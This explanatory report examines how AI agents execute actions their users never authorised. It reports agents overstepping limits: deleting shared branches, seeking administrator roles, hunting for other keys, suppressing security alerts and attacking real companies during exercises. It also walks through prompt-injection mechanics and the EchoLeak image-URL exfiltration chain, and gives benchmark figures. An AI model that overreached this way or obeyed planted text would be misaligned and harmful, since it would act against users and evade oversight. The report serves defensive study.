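# Loss of control through tool use: how untrusted documents, ambiguous permissions and failed safeguards change what an AI agent executes

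## From a request to an executed action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions as well as text. If a user asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent with access to the user's mail and bank account can find the invoice and pay it. People already use agents to write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks that span several applications. An agent may take hundreds of actions between a request and its final reply.

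What an agent executes can differ from what its user authorised. Someone may have planted instructions in a document that the agent reads. The request may be so vague that the agent has to guess. A safeguard that should have stopped an action may fail or be missing. All of this can happen even when the model is trying to do its job. Following a request through the software is the easiest way to see where each problem arises.

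### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To open a file or move money, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. The report separates the harness from the environment, the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts.

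The harness first builds the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the order for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Tool definitions and general instructions come near the beginning. A message then lists which folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask permission. A note of the working folder on the user's machine comes next, and the user's request comes last.

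The model reads this and writes either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function or command with given arguments. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model first requests a command that prints the file, but the command has not run yet. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives a simplified example in which the instructions tell the model to write the name of a weather function and a city between two tags, and the harness extracts that text from the output and calls the function.

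A proposed action must pass a permission check before it runs. In a simple version, the user decides which kinds of action always run, which need approval and which never run. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets the agent read a calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" with more stages. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run immediately. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

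If the check allows the call, the harness runs it, often with a credential (a password, key or token that lets the agent act on a system in someone's name). The harness adds the result to the context as text. Because the model keeps no memory of earlier steps, the harness sends it the whole context again, and the model proposes the next step.

Rules can therefore sit in the model's context or in the environment where its actions run. The Codex message about writable folders is text in the context, and it influences what the model proposes. The sandbox that the message describes is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, whatever the model proposes. The message and the sandbox do not always apply to the same actions. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have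 to enforce their own limits.

### A worked example

A hypothetical office agent can read mail and files, make payments and delete files. Its user, who does the accounts for a small company, types, "pay the Harlow Print invoice and clear out the old drafts". The agent is allowed to read anything the user can. The harness allows payments under £500 without asking the user, provided the payee and account number both match the company's supplier list. It asks the user before letting the agent delete anything. On an ordinary day, the log looks like this.

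| Step | What happens | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness puts the company's rules, the tool definitions and the request into the context. | **Vague phrase.** The request gives no invoice number, and "old" and "drafts" have several meanings. |
| 2 | The model calls the mail search for "Harlow Print invoice". The harness returns one email with an attachment. | **Document.** An outsider wrote the email, and anyone can send the user mail. |
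| 3 | The model calls the file reader. The harness returns the invoice: £480, due on Friday, with a bank account number. | **Document.** The attachment could contain a different account number, or a sentence addressed to the agent. |
| 4 | The model calls the payment tool. The check matches payee, account and amount, and the harness pays £480. | **Missing check.** If the harness compared only the payee's name, money could go to a stranger's account. |
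| 5 | The model lists the Drafts folder. The harness returns 14 files, nine of them unopened for a year. | **Vague phrase.** The user may have meant unsent emails, or only the drafts of one brochure. |
| 6 | The model calls the delete tool on the nine files. The user sees the list and approves it, the harness deletes them, and the model reports that both jobs are done. | **Missing check.** Without the approval, the agent's guess about "old" would be final. |

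Steps 2 and 3 put an outsider's words into the same sequence of text as the user's request, and models sometimes obey those words. Step 5 only lists a folder, which changes nothing, but the agent decides at that step which files count as "old drafts", and step 6 deletes files based on that decision.

### Intended, stated, permitted, executed

A reader of the log can also distinguish what the user meant, what the user said, what the harness permitted and what ran. The user meant something fairly definite, such as paying this month's invoice and deleting the superseded versions of a brochure, but said much less than that. The harness permitted any payment under £500 to any known supplier, and any deletion the user would click to approve. The agent made one payment and nine deletions. The differences between these four things are sometimes harmless.

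*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post from Anthropic, adapts several cases from the company's internal log of agent incidents and near misses. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched a set of them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to a colleague. In both cases the action matched the user's words well enough, but those words did not specify the target (the exact object an action affects) or the scope (how far its effects reach beyond that object).

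Even a precise request can lead an agent to attempt something the user did not ask for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked for read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the automated reviewer stopped it. Agents can also interpret a prohibition too broadly. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent told not to send Slack messages took the instruction to cover automatic security alerts and suppressed them.

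Permission is the software's approximation of something that only people can give. An authorised action is an action on a target and within a scope that the user, or someone entitled to decide, has approved. The accounts clerk authorised one payment to one printer. The payment rule allows many others, and until someone narrows it the agent could make any of them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, write this surplus as a difference between two sets. For any state *s* of the environment,

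unsafe(*s*) = executable(*s*) − authorised(*s*),

where the executable actions are those that the environment would carry out if the agent requested them.

How much a short request authorises is open to argument. Anthropic's reviewer applies a strict rule under which an action needs more than relevance to the user's goal, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a batch delete. The rule would make an agent useless if it applied to every step, since the clerk never approved searching the mail or opening an attachment. It works in Claude Code because reading and in-project edits skip the reviewer, which leaves the strict test for actions that could do real damage.

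Anthropic has also tried to measure how far executed actions departed from what users had asked for. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring each for the severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Because both percentages cover only flagged sessions, neither gives the rate in everyday use.

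### Loss of control without hostile intent

When an agent executes something outside the authorised set, we can reasonably say that its user has lost control of it, though the phrase usually means something larger. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

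For an agent with tools, a narrower definition is more useful because anyone with the logs can apply it. Ying and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, count a run as a loss of control if the agent executes an action outside the authorised set, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The model's intentions don't matter, so deleting a colleague's only copy of a contract would count even if the office agent was trying to help, whereas proposing to delete the whole Drafts folder would not count if the clerk refused. Most such events would fall under deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, who also warn that loose use of the term invites false alarms. Their warning is fair when someone calls a lost file a loss of control without saying which sense they mean.

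Ying and colleagues tested five models in 1,800 runs of simulated work across 16 domains, including mailbox sorting and calendar management. Every task was legitimate, nobody attacked the agent, and an authorised way to finish was always available. They varied how urgent the task was, whether the operator's restrictions were still in the context, and whether the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. In the main study, 55% of runs ended in a loss of control when the restrictions were gone and the forbidden action was available. No runs ended that way when there was no forbidden action to take.

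The restrictions disappeared through routine summarization. A context has a maximum length, so on long tasks the harness replaces older text with a summary. Ying and colleagues found a loss-of-control rate of 0% when the summaries kept the restrictions and 87% when they left them out. They removed the restrictions on purpose, so the 87% measures what agents do once a rule is gone, not how often real summaries drop one. Deleting the messages is still a loss of control when the agent no longer has the rule, because the operator never withdrew it and the messages are still lost. If the company enforces "ask before deleting" with a check in the harness, the rule stays in force even when a summary drops it from the office agent's context halfway through a long job.

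### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's March 2026 post lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An agent shows **overeager behaviour** when it understands the user's goal and tries to achieve it, but takes an action that goes beyond what the user approved. One agent in Anthropic's log got a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys that might work. The office agent would be overeager if the bank rejected its payment and it retried with a director's password found in an old email.

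In an **honest mistake**, the agent is wrong about the facts, particularly the blast radius, meaning how much damage the action would do if it were wrong and how irreversible that damage would be. It thinks the Drafts folder belongs only to the clerk, but the whole office shares it. Better information would prevent this deletion, but not the use of the director's password, because that agent already knew whose password it was.

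In **prompt injection**, a third party places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The invoice in step 3 is the obvious place for such text.

**A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. "We don't currently see this in practice", Anthropic wrote.

The list leaves out the user who asks for something harmful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) includes this case as "user misuse", one of three sources of risk alongside external attackers and "model misbehavior", in which the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. On model misbehavior, it adds that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

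Overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and prompt injection are the main subject from here on, but they are harder to separate from misalignment than the March list suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic had at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. It now called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to cause harm to finish the exercise, but it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. One model knew that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, having assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The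 agent that went to cancel "my job" had also picked its target by name.

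## How text in a document becomes an instruction

When the office agent opens the Harlow Print invoice in step 3, the harness copies the invoice's text into the context, after the company's rules and the clerk's request. Suppose someone has added a sentence to the invoice asking any software that reads it to make a further payment. A human assistant would question the printer's right to give such an order, but the model may make the payment, in which case the prompt injection has succeeded.

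### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, "pay" has the same embedding whether it appears in the user's request or in a document the model is reading. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the embedding therefore doesn't show whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model has to infer this from the surrounding text.

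Special markers in the surrounding text show where the developer's rules, the user's turn and a tool result each begin. Developers train models to give these parts different authority, so that the model treats a tool result as information rather than as a command. But the markers are tokens too, and they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. In the same training, the model has also learned what user requests usually sound like.

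Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model identifies the source of a text more by its markers or by the text itself when the two disagree. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

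The probe's readings also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages in which they had planted a request to send out a secret file, varying only the text around the request. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe rated the request least like user text and 70% of the time where it rated it most like user text. Some of the surrounding text may also have persuaded the model in other ways, and the four models are of moderate size, so larger ones may separate the roles better. The developer's rules had a related weakness. The later a token appeared in the context, the less the model represented it as part of those rules, and adding fresh markers made no difference.

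If the shared embedding is part of the cause, giving data its own embedding should help. Zverev and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that "pay" in an invoice and "pay" in a request enter the model as different lists of numbers. They then trained several small models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of planted instructions and from 45% to 36% on another. The method requires software to mark which text is data before the model reads it, which is easy for an email attachment.

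Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never remove the problem completely while both kinds of text go through the same processing. Imagine an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

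error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce representations in exactly the same proportions and 1 when their representations never overlap. Requests and invoices share words, so their embeddings overlap, TV is less than 1 and the observer must sometimes be wrong.

The proof is weaker than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, rather than prove it, in the deeper layers, where context has already changed each representation. They also show only that a model cannot guarantee a narrow property, which is that its decisions about tools stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but keeps its meaning. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, whatever the encoding, would have this property. The argument is still a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model alone. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that separate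 the two kinds of text by construction, including those in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls may run.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases. Many websites used to build commands in the database language SQL by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into the name field could make the database run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value, which it can store or search for but will not run.

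In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent remedy. A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so it has no separate place for untrusted text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may do so.

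Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to ignore orders inside it, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

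David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Whoever wrote the invoice cannot make payments from the company's account, but the office agent can. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

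Pant and colleagues cite buffer overflows as a precedent. In these attacks, an attacker writes data into a computer's memory that the machine then runs as code. Engineers needed about three decades of layered defences, some built into processors, to contain the problem. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because in both cases instructions and data differ in the underlying system, and a fix can enforce that difference. The disagreement is about whether a future model could have such a difference built in. The rotated embeddings of Zverev and colleagues suggest that it could to some extent, but nobody has yet shown a general-purpose model with a boundary as firm as that of a parameterised query. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, still called the problem unsolved, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP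 Researcher Warns*.

### Instructions the user wants followed

Even if every word were perfectly labelled, the agent would still face a difficulty, because much office work consists of carrying out requests in documents. The Harlow Print invoice is a request for £480 by Friday, and the clerk wants the agent to act on it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email's wording is unobjectionable, so the request's legitimacy depends on whether the head of department did approve the refund. An agent that disregards all outside text will ignore a genuine approval. Agents also load "skills", which are written procedures for particular jobs and are meant to be followed as instructions.

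Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that an agent cannot always avoid both obeying attackers and ignoring legitimate requests. Suppose an agent receives an email about a change to Harlow Print's bank details. The email would look the same whether the printer or a thief wrote it, so the agent must act on it with the same probability, *p*, in either case. The agent errs with probability *p* if a thief wrote the email and 1 − *p* if the printer did, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

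A phone call to the printer would settle the matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and that nobody can say in general how often this happens. They expect it to become more common as agents work with less supervision. A human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice, so this part of the problem is ordinary fraud. The earlier failure, in which the model acts on the invoice's words as if the clerk had typed them, is specific to language models.

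### Routes into the context

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who instead plants text where someone else's model will read it. They built test applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated tools for search, mail, contacts and memory. They also opened prepared web pages beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. The planted text steered the models in both settings, often at the first attempt. They showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

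Researchers placed some of their text in web pages, where the model could read it but a visitor could not see it. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, though ordinary search-engine tricks can attract more agents. Email lets the attacker choose the victim. In one of the simulated applications, a planted email made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the same text to them, so that their agents could read it too.

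The author of a shared file is harder to identify. Once the clerk saves the Harlow Print invoice to the company's drive, a later search can return it among the company's own documents. In code repositories, an instruction can be placed in a comment, which automated tests miss because the computer never runs comments. Greshake and colleagues used such comments to influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but the effect was much weaker when they put the comment in a larger program.

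**Tool descriptions** enter the context before the agent opens any document, because the model needs them to know what each tool does. If the accounts office installs an invoice reader from an outside supplier, that supplier writes part of the text the agent starts with and may be able to change it later.

Stored memory lets planted text outlast the session it arrived in. Greshake and colleagues had a model save planted text to its notes, then reset the model. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and then it followed the planted text again. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a later case in which someone persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" and link to it from its memory file. The document was on a website where that person could still edit it. After they added new rules, the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent emails that nobody had authorised.

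### Three effects on execution

Planted text can add an action to the log, change the details of an action that belongs there, or make the agent leave out an action that belongs there. A payment check handles these three cases very differently.

A document can add an action to the agent's task. Suppose the invoice includes small print instructing payment software to settle an older balance of £450 along with the current bill. The office agent pays the £480 and then calls the payment tool again for the £450. The second payment passes the same check as the first because the harness checks each payment separately. If the added action had been a deletion, the harness would have asked the clerk, who might have questioned why a printing bill required one.

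An agent can also take an action its user has not approved when nobody is attacking it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague makes two requests at once. The agent's user had authorised one request but not the other, which required writing to somebody outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

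**Wrong arguments.** The agent calls the right tool but fills in a value that the attacker chose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. The obvious value to change on an invoice is the account number, but the office agent's harness would stop that payment because the number would not match the supplier list. The payment reference is less well protected. Suppose Harlow Print uses the reference to decide whose bill a transfer settles, and another customer who also owes £480 emails the clerk their own reference as a "correction". The mail search in step 2 now returns two emails, and the agent uses the wrong reference. The check passes because the sum and account are right, but the payment settles the other customer's bill.

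Wang and colleagues built 144 tasks of this kind in banking, travel and office work, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that ran. With no defence, 93% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and 58% against GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Neither figure measures the strongest current models. Three defences designed to stop planted instructions still let through 69% to 79% of attacks on the Qwen model. One reason is that the planted text need not contain a command. The email with the false reference only makes a factual claim. Calling this prompt injection stretches the usual meaning of the term, but the email still changes what the agent executes.

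Wang and colleagues propose tracing each argument back to the passage that supplied it, then checking whether the user's task entitles that source to decide that fact. The agent may use the other customer's email to learn that a customer exists, but not to set the reference on Harlow Print's invoice. On the Qwen model, this cut successful attacks from 93% to 9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 90% to 83%. When the researchers removed the entitlement check, 62.5% of attacks succeeded, even though the system still checked that some passage supported the value.

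Planted text can also make an agent omit an action. Suppose an email in the same thread says that the printer has withdrawn the invoice and will send a new one. The agent reads it, makes no payment and tells the clerk that nothing is due. Because the agent proposes no payment, there is nothing for the payment rule to block or for an automated reviewer to check if it looks only at proposed actions. The clerk finds out when Harlow Print asks for its money. Greshake and colleagues produced the same effect in Bing Chat with planted text that told it not to search, which worked often but not always. Other planted text made it leave *The New York Times* out of its answers.

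The omitted action may be a precaution. If the office agent were responsible for comparing account numbers with the supplier list, it might skip the comparison after reading in a note that somebody had already done it. In the running example the harness makes the comparison, so the note would have no effect.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) provides a case study with a timeline.

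Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. An attacker outside the organisation sent the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee asked Copilot a question, its search could return that email along with internal material, and all of it went into one context. The planted instructions directed Copilot to take the most sensitive information in that context and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, without a click, and that request carried the information to a server the attacker controlled.

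Microsoft had safeguards at several of these points. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but this email read like ordinary instructions to an employee, and Ravia notes that such mail is inherently difficult to detect. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot had no tool for sending mail, but the software that displayed its answer turned part of that answer into an outgoing message.

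Anything in Copilot's context could have left the organisation this way, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved for the question. Only the researchers are known to have exploited the flaw. Microsoft found no sign of attacks and said that no customers were affected. It gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

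Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes. Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and organisations can reportedly exclude outside messages from some of its work. These changes closed the known path and reduced how much untrusted text reaches the model, but Copilot still reads the mail it receives and the user's question as parts of one sequence.

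Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of something already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a planted email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

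A few months after EchoLeak, OpenAI fixed a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. An email could contain hidden instructions for the agent to find private information and visit a web address with that information in it. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines and network might have seen nothing.

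## How often planted instructions succeed

Suppose a thief sends the office agent 1,000 versions of the Harlow Print invoice, each asking for an extra £450, and the agent pays four times. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts after which the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action, so here it is 0.4%. Published rates vary widely, even for a single model. In 2026, testers recorded 0% for Claude Opus 5 in one study and 91% in another. An extra safeguard accounts for part of that gap, and the choice of attacks accounts for much of the rest.

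Testers can replay a fixed set of attacks or use an adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt after seeing how the model responds. They can allow one attempt or hundreds, and can show the attacker the agent's whole conversation or none of it. They also decide whether an attack counts if the agent's reply gives it away. If the office agent pays the £450 and says so in its report, the clerk can ring the bank that afternoon, but if the report mentions only the £480, the clerk may not notice until the end of the month.

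### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents that call tools obey instructions planted in outside data. InjecAgent, from the same year, sorts such attacks by the harm they cause. Later benchmarks, such as OS-Harm and WASP, cover agents that operate a computer through its screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks, including these four. None of the eight required the attack to stay hidden from the user or had regular updates.

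A benchmark that isn't updated soon becomes too easy, because developers learn to stop the attacks it contains while attackers move on to others. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers easily defeated defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

Adaptive attackers also differ in what they can see. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that use the model's probability scores to improve an attack, and another that sees only the model's text output. Someone who attacks a stranger's agent by emailing it an invoice usually sees neither the scores nor the text.

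### A public competition

One large public measurement comes from a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for shares of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

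The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that work through a screen. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, one place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action related to the request. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controlled the wording of a marketing email. To win, the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

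In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply concealed both the action and the planted text. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. The full record of tool calls is often available but usually too long to check properly.

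Planted instructions succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The concealment rule lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 the corresponding share was 24%, so counting open compliance would roughly quadruple its rate, to about 2%. The higher rates are more useful for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, because disclosing the action in the final reply does not undo it.

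The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts.

Participants knew far more than an ordinary attacker would, because they could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and were told the exact tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn (one user request and the tool calls that follow it), not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

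"Upper bound" fairly describes what the participants knew, but a determined specialist could still exceed these rates, because they average the results of experts and beginners and exclude attacks that the agent openly reported. On the other hand, the organisers asked suppliers to switch off separate filters that a deployed product might use, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

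Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on a strong one. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

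Across all the models, the correlation between general ability and resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

Newer models have since replaced those in the competition. In the reruns, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has moved from the Claude 4.5 family to Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026 with the post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

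### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs compared newer models inside two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen them beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

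None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where an automated reviewer checks proposed actions. When the testers bypassed Claude Code's permission checks, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time in its Full Access mode.

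It is hard to tell from these figures how much protection auto mode adds, because the Claude models followed almost none of the planted instructions even without it. More of them succeeded in Codex without its reviewer, and the success rate fell by more than two thirds when the reviewer was used.

Anthropic paid for this comparison between its own product and a competitor's, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. The choice of attacks is another limitation. The testers had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results, and nobody revised them against the models and reviewers under test. Using these attacks may have made the test harder for the newer Claude models if they share the old one's weaknesses, or easier if Anthropic had already trained those weaknesses away.

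Trajectory Labs also used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. That omission matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, and that the new version could change the results.

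### Newer figures from system cards

A system card is a report on a model's tests that developers publish when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models.

The fixed attacks came from an updated version of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others.

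For the adaptive test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its results. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the new models. It also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results for models using extended reasoning. The last column shows results with probes added, which screen tool output before the model acts on it.

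| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker, with probes: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
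| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

The success rate of planted instructions against Claude Opus 5 rose from under 3% to 91% when a stronger attacker replaced the earlier one and nothing else changed. Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Claude Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test. Real attackers rarely get to rehearse on the exact task they will face, and 200 attempts would give a defender many chances to notice them.

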